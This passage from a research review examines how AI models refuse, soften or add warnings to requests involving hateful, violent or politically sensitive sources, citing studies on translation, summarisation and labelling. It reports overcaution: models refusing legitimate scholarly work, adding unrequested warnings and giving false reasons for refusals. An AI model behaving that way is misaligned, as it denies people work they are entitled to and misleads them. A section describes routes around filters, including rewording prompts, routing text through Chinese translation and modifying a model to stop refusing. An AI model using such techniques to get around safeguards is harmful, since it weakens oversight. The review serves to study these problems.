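The evidence on extremism is thinner. Greene and Shapiro, in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, tested four models in 2025 with opinion questions based on news headlines. They asked each model for a yes answer, a no answer and a social media post arguing each side. No model refused anything. Models sometimes wrote a post for the wrong side, but terrorism was the only topic where this never happened when the user requested a post arguing "no". The study had only 11 questions about terrorism, though, and requesting an opinion on the news is quite different from requesting a summary of an extremist manifesto, as a researcher might.

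### Politics in general

On other political subjects, Greene and Shapiro found many of these reversals. When asked for a post answering "no" to a question, GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3% of the time. Reversals were much rarer in direct answers than in posts, as in the Future of Free Speech tests. GPT-4o classified the posts and was 89% accurate in human checks, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The reversals still help to explain how one study can report no refusals while another, of some of the same companies' models, reports many. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted a reply that contradicted the request as a refusal, whereas Greene and Shapiro counted it as soft moderation.

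Models also rarely refuse simple requests for information about politicians. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals.

Noels and colleagues also looked for what the answers left out. For each figure, another AI model recorded whether an answer mentioned contributions or damage to human rights and development goals, and whether it linked the person to crimes such as genocide. If most models mentioned something and one did not, they counted the omission as "soft censorship". Their example is an account of Joseph Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. A student reading it would see no refusal and might never learn that something was missing. Some models refused or omitted much more about politicians from their developer's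 own country than about foreign ones.

This method can catch a model that departs from the others, but it misses anything that most of them leave out. It can also count short answers as censored, since the prompt was only "Tell me about" followed by a name. A model that writes two paragraphs where others write six will omit more, even if no one intended the omissions.

The highest recent refusal rates on political subjects come from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Claude would write a pamphlet against President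 Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, so neither Thai nor Saudi law governed the user. The Board could not determine why the models behaved as they did. The models may have learned restrictive norms from their training text, or their developers may have deliberately imposed limits. When the Board asked for opinions about governments instead of for flyers and poems, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

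The Board tested how models handle criticism of those in power, so its results do not give a refusal rate for work on prejudice. They are somewhat relevant when the persecutor is a government. For example, an exile group that wants a flyer about its own persecution is asking for the kind of material the models often refused. The test does not show whether naming a persecuted minority would make a refusal more or less likely.

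The Board's work also gives users a reason to distrust the explanations that come with refusals. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles. Microsoft's chatbot had given a similarly false explanation for its deleted Holocaust answer. Under Penney's theory, a false explanation could still change behaviour, because a user who believes the rule exists may stop asking for anything it would cover.

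### Softened answers

In the largest study of soft moderation, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models in 13 languages, using connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They called a complete refusal hard moderation. Soft moderation included partial answers, changes of subject, ethical lectures, referrals to helplines and false statements. They trained a classifier to detect soft moderation because general-purpose models missed too many cases.

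Hate speech and a mixed category of generally unsafe requests drew the most moderation, ahead of politics and religion. But the queries included "I hate Jews" and a question about building a bomb. An ethical objection is a reasonable reply to the first, and a provider's rules would normally forbid answering the second. The study therefore measures how models react to provocative input and can't show how often they wrongly turn away someone studying such input.

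Its comparisons between languages are more useful here, because the language of a question should not change what a user is allowed to learn. The classifier labelled 14.3% of German cases and 24.9% of Zulu cases as soft moderation. A scholar of apartheid who works in Zulu might therefore get evasive answers more often than a colleague who works in German. The researchers suggest gaps in the training data and intentional bias as possible causes. Gaps in the data seem more likely to me for a language with relatively little text online, since a model that interprets a question poorly may well give a vague answer.

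Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated replies to German political statements 74% more often when the connection came from India than when it came from Brazil.

Moderated replies were about half as long as the others on average. That average includes both one-line refusals and evasive answers, so it doesn't measure how much a user loses from evasive answers alone. Short answers can also be complete. In the study of books challenged in American schools, the clearest sign of softening was added warnings, which make an answer longer.

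### The website and the programming interface

Most of these audits queried the models through a programming interface, as other software does. Scholars who process large collections also use this interface, but teachers and reporters are more likely to type into a website. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues checked 12 prompts per model by hand in the public chat versions and found no significant difference in refusals.

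To look for subtler differences, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both channels in October 2025. Two of the researchers and two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, then compared each pair of answers. The table shows how many pairs each judge considered more heavily moderated on one channel than on the other. In the remaining pairs, the judge saw no difference or reached no verdict.

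| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: interface more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: interface more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. All three rows lean that way, but the gaps that the researchers and GPT-4o recorded are small enough to arise by chance. The conclusion rests heavily on Claude, which rated ChatGPT's website as more moderated in 78 pairs, compared with three for the researchers. A separate classifier that scored each answer on its own also found more moderation on ChatGPT's website but found the reverse for Gemini, labelling 89% of the interface answers and 78% of the website answers as moderated. For hate speech, GPT-4o found no difference between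 Gemini's website and interface.

Many of the judges' disagreements were over answers that combined real information with cautionary language, which one judge read as filtering and another as responsible context. Any percentage for soft moderation, in this study or any other, therefore depends on who or what does the judging. Answer length does not resolve these disagreements either, since ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its interface answers, while Gemini's were shorter.

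*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also reports differences between the two channels, with three of four models flattering or siding with users more on the website than through the programming interface. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one measure, scoring 82.3% through the interface and 43.0% on the website. A researcher who tests a tool through a script before recommending it to a class should repeat the test on the version students will use.

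Lipphardt and colleagues' own audit is the clearest case of obstructed research among these audits. They planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge so that the panel would include a model from each company under test. The judge had to read the original statements, including "I hate Jews!", and the replies. Gemini blocked every attempt to judge moderation, on stated safety grounds, so the study went ahead without a Google judge. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for this model, so either the researchers' settings differed from the default or something else caused the block.

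The same model had answered 91% of the Future of Free Speech prompts and every request from Greene and Shapiro, also through the programming interface. How often it argued about controversial subjects did not predict whether it would classify text for a study of hate speech.

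## What happens when scholars run hateful or violent sources through AI tools?

Scholars of hatred and violence often make transformation requests, in which they give an AI tool a text and ask it to translate, summarize, label or rewrite it. In tests, failure rates range from zero to almost half, depending on the model, the task and how graphic the source is. Some failures are obvious and waste an afternoon of the scholar's time, while others go unnoticed and end up in the findings.

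### An Ottoman prisoner's memoir

Tekgürler tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the memoir of Osman Agha of Timișoara, who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria in the late seventeenth century and finished the book in 1724. It describes battles, beatings, a sexual assault and love affairs. Tekgürler chose it partly because everyone in it died long ago, so the test exposed no living victim's story.

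Tekgürler sent the text one sentence at a time, using code adapted from a Google sample program. After two passes, 174 of the 755 Ottoman sentences (23%) remained untranslated. The filter also blocked 327 of the 1,699 sentences (19%) in a published German translation. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the body doesn't explain the 14% figure.

The German test makes it less likely that Gemini failed on Ottoman Turkish simply because it processes the language poorly. Ottoman Turkish is extinct and has few digital resources, but the filter blocked almost as large a share of the German text, and German has plenty of digital resources.

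The next table adds up Tekgürler's counts for each of Google's four categories. Many sentences triggered more than one category, so the rows overlap.

| Category triggered | Ottoman (174 blocked) | German (327 blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

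Google lets customers set each filter category separately, but a historian who switched off only the hate speech filter would have recovered none of the blocked Ottoman sentences and just seven of the German ones, because the rest had triggered at least one other category.

The filter's severity scores usually rose with its probability scores, which measure its confidence. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 1.5 Pro used both scores by default and could block text when either one reached the level the customer had chosen. The filter could therefore block a sentence with a low severity score because its probability score was high.

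This seems to have happened to an eyewitness account of Austrian soldiers robbing and killing Muslims. Officers on horseback shot a few soldiers to stop them, but the others carried on. The filter gave the passage low severity scores, 0.28 for harassment and 0.36 for hate speech, but its confidence was above 60% in both categories and it blocked the passage. A historian who relied on the output would have lost evidence of the killings and of the officers' attempt to stop them.

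Only one Ottoman sentence triggered all four categories. In it, a captor beats Osman Agha and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles. The Ottoman word for workshop, *kerhâne*, means brothel in modern Turkish, and Tekgürler believes this is why the filter gave the sentence a medium severity score for sexual content. With the adjustable filters switched off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

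The filter also gave one sentence a severity score of 0.87 for sexual content. In it, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant, but doesn't describe any sexual act in detail. This is another example of the use–mention problem, because the speaker can't accuse the man of assault without mentioning it.

Switching off the filters did not unblock everything. Gemini still did not translate a passage about a sexual encounter with a fifteen-year-old girl until Tekgürler changed her age to twenty. It also failed to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old says that she was sexually assaulted. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, and that customers cannot disable them. In this case, the protections also blocked a victim's statement.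 Tekgürler gives examples of what changed with the filters off but no total, so the share of the 174 sentences that would have been translated is unknown.

Among the blocked sentences, those flagged for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content together were more common near the beginning, when enemy soldiers capture Osman Agha, and near the end, when he escapes in disguise. Those flagged as sexually explicit clustered around his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman. The machine translation would therefore make his captivity seem calmer and less sexual than he described it.

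Sending isolated sentences may have increased the number of blocks, because the filter had no surrounding text to indicate that they came from a memoir. Sending whole pages would provide more context, but one offending sentence might then block an entire page.

### Newer models

The 23% figure describes a product that scholars no longer have to use, since Google has stopped applying its adjustable filters by default.

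Newer models also read historical documents much more accurately. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* reports a test on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67% of characters wrong, at about one cent a page. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), researchers used language models to correct the text of scanned newspapers and cut the error rate to as little as 1.53% of characters.

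American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) describes an editor's use of Gemini 3 Pro to transcribe the letters of Presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. The model read even notoriously bad handwriting well, but it once turned "Vetos" into "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about presidential power. The editor would use it for first drafts and keep every round of human proofreading.

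These tests measured accuracy on fairly ordinary letters, records and newspapers, so they can't show how often the same tools would refuse to process a collection of lynching reports.

The best recent evidence on violent documents comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Staff there use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries, and criminal rulings often trigger refusals or unwanted warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 100 severe passages from public rulings, most of them about sexual offences. They made 5,200 requests to translate or summarise the passages in four languages, and ran each request three times.

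| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals would miss. Court staff can see such warnings as attempts to influence their view of a case. A scholar could delete one by hand, but a script that collects thousands of translations would save the warnings as if they were part of the documents.

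The target language also affected the results. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. About 27% of the variation in outcomes came from chance differences between repeated runs of the same request.

Wuhrmann and colleagues chose these passages for their severity, so the rates are not estimates for everyday work. Problems were rare outside the worst 100 of the 648 candidate passages, which came from more than 15,000 rulings. The researchers also acknowledge that refusing such content would be expected outside a court. But while building the test, they found that most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages, so they used Grok 4.3, which has weaker safeguards.

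### Survivors' testimony

A real research project on gun violence had a much higher failure rate. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to label the themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington area who had survived violent injuries. Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused an average of 44% of requests. They left up to 65% of some men's accounts unlabelled.

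The models most often gave graphic violence as the reason for refusing. Sometimes they declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing violence against themselves. The most offensive anti-Black slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers were not using it to insult anyone. The models often refused passages about race and sexual activity too, which were two main subjects of the original study. Some prompts told the model that it was an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences, but this did not prevent the refusals.

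Zhu and colleagues found no link between how much a model refused and how well its output matched the themes human coders identified. The best run of each of the two models found all 11 of the humans' final themes, which suggests that the passages the models did code still contained the main themes. However, those runs produced about 3,000 and 7,000 labels, so some probably matched by chance. After the researchers grouped the labels into a manageable list, each run matched only 36% of the human themes.

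The models, from 2024, had one billion and eight billion parameters, a rough measure of size. The researchers chose them because a poorly funded project could afford to run them and could keep the interviews on university servers. A large current model might refuse far less, but some researchers cannot pay for one or are not allowed to send it confidential testimony.

Scholars have used language models on large collections of equally painful material. *Unsupervised Location Mapping for Narrative Corpora* (2025) used them to trace places in a collection of 1,000 Holocaust testimonies that averaged more than 23,000 words each. *The Shape of Testimony* (2026) used OpenAI models throughout its comparison of oral history archives, with samples checked by hand. These projects dealt with places and the structure of interviews, which may be easier for a model to handle than translating the most violent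 passages in full.

A tool can also process a testimony and drop its most important detail. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* describes an experiment by the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff. One survivor, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into a Polish forest in 1942. ChatGPT's summary of her testimony left out that her mother had cut her own finger and wet Luisa's lips with the blood to relieve the child's thirst.

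Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports Burzlaff's explanation that AI systems summarise without listening or interpreting. This explanation does not depend on a content filter. Any summary omits things, and a model may favour common events over unusual ones. To show that safety training caused the omissions, someone would have to compare the summary with one of an equally unusual but harmless story.

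Added moral commentary is easier to attribute to a model's training, although it can be inconsistent. In *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), researchers asked three early chatbots about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. ChatGPT included moralising statements in 40% to 50% of its answers. Google's Bard included them in more than 80% of its answers to English questions about atrocities against Poles, but about a quarter as often in its answers to Russian ones. These chatbots are now obsolete, and the researchers asked them questions instead of giving them sources.

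Complaints from individual users are harder to weigh. In a July 2025 post on Adobe's support forum, *KI Assistent filtert alles zum Thema Nationalsozialismus*, theresa_0089 wrote that the company's AI assistant filtered out everything about National Socialism in a critical scholarly text. A volunteer expert suggested using other tools. The post doesn't include the text or any error message, so the account is unconfirmed.

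Comparable tests of extremist manifestos or recruitment material are hard to find. The closest is the audit in which Gemini would not judge replies to hateful statements. Studies of hateful posts and wartime propaganda provide some of the missing evidence.

### Rewriting hate speech

Researchers and moderators sometimes ask a model to detoxify a post, which means removing the abuse while keeping the point. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task, using about 47,000 hateful or offensive English posts from three collections. The models, most of them small or already old, included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

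Models sometimes refused even when Im and colleagues asked them to make hateful text less hateful. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on one collection, to 32.5%, for Mixtral on another. Social groups are also mentioned most often in HateXplain, the collection with the highest refusal rates. Im and colleagues counted a rewrite with added moral advice as a refusal, so these rates overstate how often users received no rewrite.

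To find out whether the models refused some subjects more than others, the researchers calculated a bias ratio for each type of target:

bias ratio = share of the refused posts / share of all the posts

A ratio of 1 means the models refused posts about a target in proportion to their share of the collection. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, at least 1.16 for race and ethnicity, and 0.81 for gender and sex. If posts about religion made up 10% of a collection, they would make up about 15% of the refusals.

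These ratios do not prove that the models treat equally hateful posts differently. Refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than their collection's average, and posts about nationality or religion may have been more toxic. Swear words seemed to matter less, since only about 20% of the refused posts in HateXplain contained one.

The high ratio for nationality complicates the earlier finding that GPT-4 rarely flagged replies to hatred of migrants. A scholar of xenophobia might have little trouble with one tool or task and a lot with another.

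Refusals also varied by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. The collections differed in content as well as language, but the researchers used the contrast to find a way to reduce refusals. They translated HateXplain's English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them, and translated the results back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%.

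This remedy suits a moderator who needs a polite paraphrase better than a historian who needs exact words, because two translations and a rewrite can easily lose an allusion or a shade of contempt. Im and colleagues suspect that it works because safety training is weaker in Chinese. If so, better training could bring the refusals back.

### Labels that drift towards "neutral"

A model can answer every request and still distort a study if its labels are consistently wrong in one direction. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, a study from the University of Amsterdam and Renmin University of China, Rogers and Zhang (2025) asked whether safety training causes this kind of error. They re-examined posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. In their earlier work, GPT-3.5 had labelled most of the posts neutral, while experts who read them closely judged most to be pro-Russian.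 One post that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral and the experts labelled pro-Russian reported the capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier.

Rogers and Zhang gave the same Weibo posts and instructions to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. An earlier study had ranked these models' caution by prompting them to complete stereotypes about more than 170 social groups. Llama was the most cautious, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four models labelled most of the posts neutral, and the more cautious the model, the larger its share of neutral labels.

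The evidence that more cautious models label more posts neutral is weak, though the link is plausible because safety training rewards balanced and inoffensive answers. The models differed greatly in caution but only slightly in the share of posts they labelled neutral. Falcon, which often completed offensive stereotypes, still labelled most posts neutral. Four models would also fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24.

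The instructions suggest another explanation. They included examples of partisan slang, such as an insulting name for Ukrainian soldiers, and defined a neutral post as one that gives factual updates without assigning blame. A Russian talking point written like a news report could fit that definition. The experts recognised the talking point because they knew the propaganda. A model might miss it because it lacked that knowledge, however its makers had trained it to behave.

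Whatever the cause, the labels change the conclusion. The experts found Chinese social media amplifying Russian propaganda, while the models labelled the discussion mostly neutral, a result that happens to match the Chinese government's official position. Rogers and Zhang worry that researchers will take agreement between several models as proof that the labels are right and skip close reading. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

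### How missing items bias a study

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher collects 1,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful, and asks an AI tool to label them. The tool's filter drops 20% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others. That removes 60 hateful posts and 14 others, leaving 926 posts, of which 240 are hateful. If the tool labels all of these correctly, the measured share of hateful posts is 25.9% instead of the true 30%.

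This is non-random missing data, and a larger collection would not fix it. If *p* is the true share of hateful posts, *a* the share of those that the filter drops and *b* the share of the others that it drops, then

measured share = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula gives *p*, so the losses shrink the study but do not bias the share. The table shows other invented cases.

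| Case | Hateful posts dropped | Other posts dropped | Posts left | Measured share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Equal losses (10% of each) | 30 | 70 | 900 | 30.0% |
| Starting case (20% and 2%) | 60 | 14 | 926 | 25.9% |
| Stricter filter (40% and 2%) | 120 | 14 | 866 | 20.8% |
| Looser filter (5% and 2%) | 15 | 14 | 971 | 29.4% |

The bias can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose the provider loosens the filter halfway through a two-year study, so the starting case applies only in the first year. The measured share of hateful posts would rise from 25.9% to 29.4%, even though only the filter had changed. A comparison between two communities could be biased in the same way if one used words that the filter caught more often.

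The effect can be larger for the worst material. Suppose 100 of the 300 hateful posts threaten violence, and the filter drops 50 of them along with ten milder hateful posts. Threats would then fall from 33% of hateful posts to 21%. The filter in the Ottoman memoir test also blocked some kinds of content more than others. The Llama models were especially likely to refuse interview passages that contained a slur or described an injury.

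If the tool reports each failure, the researcher knows that 74 posts are missing. Any number of them could be hateful, so the true share must lie between 24.0% and 31.4%. Reading the 74 posts would give the exact share. If the tool drops them silently, the researcher doesn't know to correct for them and will publish 25.9% with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Worse still, a program that treats a blank as "not hateful" would report 24.0%.

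Wrong labels are even harder to detect than empty cells, because every row in the spreadsheet contains an answer. To find them, someone has to read a sample of the items, including some that the tool labelled neutral.

### Ways round a filter

The easiest option is to change the settings, although Gemini's "off" setting has a small drawback for researchers. Google explains that it returns no safety information, so a scholar can't see which passages the filter would have flagged. Other blocks can remain even with the filters off. In *How can I turn off all safety filters?*, a developer of a document-scanning tool complained that Gemini still blocked some users' private documents, with reasons such as "BLOCKLIST" and "CITATION", which lie outside the four adjustable categories. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, customers could adjust the thresholds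 themselves but needed approval to switch the filters off.

Explaining the work to the model sometimes helps. When Wuhrmann and colleagues added one sentence identifying Llama as an assistant at the Swiss court, its refusal rate halved on a set of requests that included many it had previously refused. A much longer instruction that explicitly allowed violent content reduced the warnings but had only a moderate effect on refusals. The test was small, and the researchers do not explain the difference. A scholar may have to try several wordings, and one that works with one model may not work with another.

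Scholars can also switch models. In Tekgürler's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's translation overlapped slightly more with the published English version than Gemini 1.5's did, although both scores were low. Tekgürler does not say how often Claude refused, but a historian could have switched to it without losing quality. Using a second model only for the passages that the first one blocked is riskier, because the most violent passages would come from a different model and a change in tone might reflect the switch rather than the source.

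Running an open-weight model locally avoids the company's external filter and keeps confidential material on the scholar's own machines. Keeping material local matters to extremism researchers, some of whom have lost social media accounts over what they study. However, a downloaded model keeps its safety training, and the 44% refusal rate in the gun violence study came from open-weight models. Qwen3 refused none of the Swiss rulings, which shows that the choice of model matters more than whether it is open. Wuhrmann and colleagues also modified Llama so that it stopped refusing, but this made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and they did not release it.

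Running a model locally also costs money. In the gun violence study, the smaller Llama needed about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many ordinary computers have, and the larger one needed 34. Small models may not be good enough for archival work. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, small models tended to add their own text when researchers asked them to correct scanning errors.

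Using human coders avoids refusals. The three people who coded the gun violence interviews understood the men's dialect and did not stop when they reached descriptions of injuries. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the emotional burden of reading such accounts. The coders spent about 35 hours on 21 interviews, while a machine run took 3.4 hours on average. The machine saved less time than this difference, because someone still had to check thousands of labels.

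For many projects, the most practical method is to let a model do the first pass, record every failure, and give the failed items to a person. The researcher in the invented example would read 74 posts instead of 1,000, plus a sample of the rest to check the labels. A historian of the Ottoman Empire could check Gemini's draft and translate the remaining 174 sentences by hand.

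## What do journalists and teachers run into?

Journalists and teachers work with much of the same hateful and violent material as historians, but journalists usually have less time, and teachers have to consider what children will read. The evidence on journalists consists of individual cases, most involving one person and one tool. The main evidence on teachers is the large study of challenged books, in which general-purpose assistants often added warnings but almost never refused. A chatbot made for schools did worse when a historian tried to discuss who was to blame for Anne Frank's death.

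### Translating, summarising and illustrating the news

Newsrooms already use AI to transcribe and translate on a large scale. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, Reuters journalists used an AI video tool to transcribe almost 7,000 minutes of material in 70 languages in one month. If a filter blocked even 1% of that, they would have to transcribe about 70 minutes by hand. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* identifies obstacles other than filters, including unequal access to the tools and an uneven supply of good training data. Filters are unlikely to affect a program that only turns speech into text. They are more likely to intervene when a reporter then asks an assistant to translate or summarise what a witness said.

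Journalists have been able to use AI on violent material in at least one urgent story. On 27 August 2025, an attacker killed two children and wounded 21 other people at a church in Minneapolis, leaving hundreds of pages written in fake Cyrillic letters. *Star Tribune's AI lab transforms breaking news coverage with human-AI collaboration* (Allbritton and The Copilot, 2025) describes how the Minnesota Star Tribune used AI to translate the pages within hours instead of weeks. The newsroom got the translation it needed, although a cautious filter might be expected to block a mass killer's manifesto.

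Reporters who use AI to search court records or leaked files could have the same trouble as the Swiss court staff, whose AI models sometimes refused to process the most severe passages of criminal rulings. A keyword search would still find such passages, but a reporter who used AI summaries to decide which of 10,000 files to open could miss the worst ones.

JournalismAI's *Babel* describes the Ukrainian outlet Babel's YouTube history series, which relies on the historian Serhiy Pyvovarov, whom the military called up in 2024. The team planned to continue the series with a video avatar from the company Synthesia. Synthesia refused to process the material because it restricts historical and political themes, so the team used an AI-generated voice instead.

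The series went ahead, though viewers complained that the voice was too cheerful for such sad stories. Each piece also took more than a day to edit, because the team had to regenerate the audio until the names and dates were stressed correctly. The refusal didn't cause all of this extra work, since the team had planned to use a voice generator from the start. Synthesia may also have been right to refuse by its own standards, because a company that sells realistic video avatars has good reason to worry about political fakes.

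El Touny (2026) reports in *Silenced by Design* that Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise two published texts about the use of AI in the Gaza war: an article in +972 Magazine about Lavender, an Israeli military system, and a report by the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Copilot cited "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied without adding warnings.

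El Touny suggests that Copilot refused because the subject was politically sensitive and the violence was graphic. He bases this on an existing list of refusal types and Copilot's own explanation, but chatbots' explanations of their refusals are often unreliable. A technical problem may also have kept Copilot from opening the pages. A reporter with access to all four assistants would have lost a few minutes. El Touny is more concerned about people whose country or employer gives them only Copilot, who could easily include reporters at a newsroom that has approved a single tool.

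In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Peter Isackson, a columnist at the online magazine Fair Observer, describes asking Gemini in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match. Gemini refused, citing its safety filters, but freely answered a similar question in English. Language may have made the difference, and larger tests have also found that models moderate some languages more than others. However, Isackson's two questions were not identical, and models can respond differently to the same request.

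GDELT Project's *ChatGPT Experiments* describes an older case, in which ChatGPT gave a warning instead of a refusal. Asked to summarise a Russian television news broadcast, it displayed a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy. GDELT, which monitors news media around the world, had not written any of the broadcast. This is another example of the use–mention problem, here affecting people whose job is to monitor propaganda. The notice could also make a less experienced user wonder whether summarising Russian news was against the rules.

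Image generators have also had restrictions. Nover reported in *AI doesn't understand race* (2024) that OpenAI's DALL-E refused to draw an American soldier in the Second World War. It drew American soldiers from the First World War and earlier conflicts, but none from later ones. The explanation it generated was that such pictures could glorify or trivialise sensitive events, and that the First World War was "further removed in time". Its rival Midjourney drew American and German soldiers from various wars but never included a swastika.

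The test is out of date, since image generators have changed a great deal since 2024. Even then, the loss to journalism was probably small, because photographs of the Second World War are plentiful and a newspaper has good reason to print a real one instead of an invented scene. A generator that leaves out swastikas would matter more to someone illustrating an event that nobody photographed, because the picture would not show who the perpetrators were.

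These cases can't show how often journalists meet refusals, because people are more likely to write about a refused question than about a summary that worked. The available survey evidence covers other concerns. In a Reuters Institute survey of British journalists, reported by Press Gazette, 83% were strongly concerned about AI's effect on public trust and 81% about its effect on accuracy. Only 4% said their newsroom had fully or extensively integrated AI, so many respondents may have had little chance to run into a filter at work.

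Press organisations have also focused on other dangers. A report on AI and press freedom quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, attributes a chilling effect to the use of AI for mass surveillance and discusses filtering by private platforms separately.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, has raised the opposite complaint, which Euronews covers in *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Chatbots should not present Russian state propaganda as fact to someone asking for the news, but they do need to process a propaganda broadcast that a reporter pastes in. If a provider responded to RSF's complaint by blocking all text from those outlets, the GDELT Project's work would become harder.

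### Books challenged in American schools

Yu and colleagues studied 200 books from the American Library Association's records of formal challenges between 2000 and 2023. A challenge is a written request to remove or restrict a book, and many fail. Sexual content was the recorded reason for 40% of the books, LGBTQ themes for 25%, race or racism for 20%, politics for 10% and religion for 5%. The books challenged over race include Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Hate U Give*.

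The researchers matched these with 200 books of similar period and genre with no challenges recorded on the association's lists, such as *Jane Eyre* and *Life of Pi*. They collected the six models' answers in February 2026. Challenged books accounted for 27 of the 30 refusals. DeepSeek refused most often but still answered 3,390 of the 3,400 requests about challenged books.

They searched the answers for hedging, such as "consider whether", as well as warnings. A manual check of a tenth of the answers agreed with the automatic labels 94% of the time. The gaps in the next table are the differences between challenged and other books, in percentage points.

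| Model | Answers with warnings, challenged books | Answers with warnings, other books | Gap in warnings | Gap in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 | 4.0 |

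Grok warned most often, although an earlier Grok model had answered every prompt in the Future of Free Speech test. A model that hardly ever refuses can therefore still add many warnings. A third of the answers about unchallenged books also contained warnings, so teachers would see many of them whichever books they taught. Answers about challenged and unchallenged books were almost the same length, which suggests that the warnings didn't replace much other content.

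The wording of the question made a large difference. The next table shows results for eight of the 17 requests, averaged across the six models.

| Request | Gap in warnings | Gap in hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Library catalogue note on why the book has been challenged | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| Lesson plan for a teacher's 10th-grade class | 18.8 | 2.3 |
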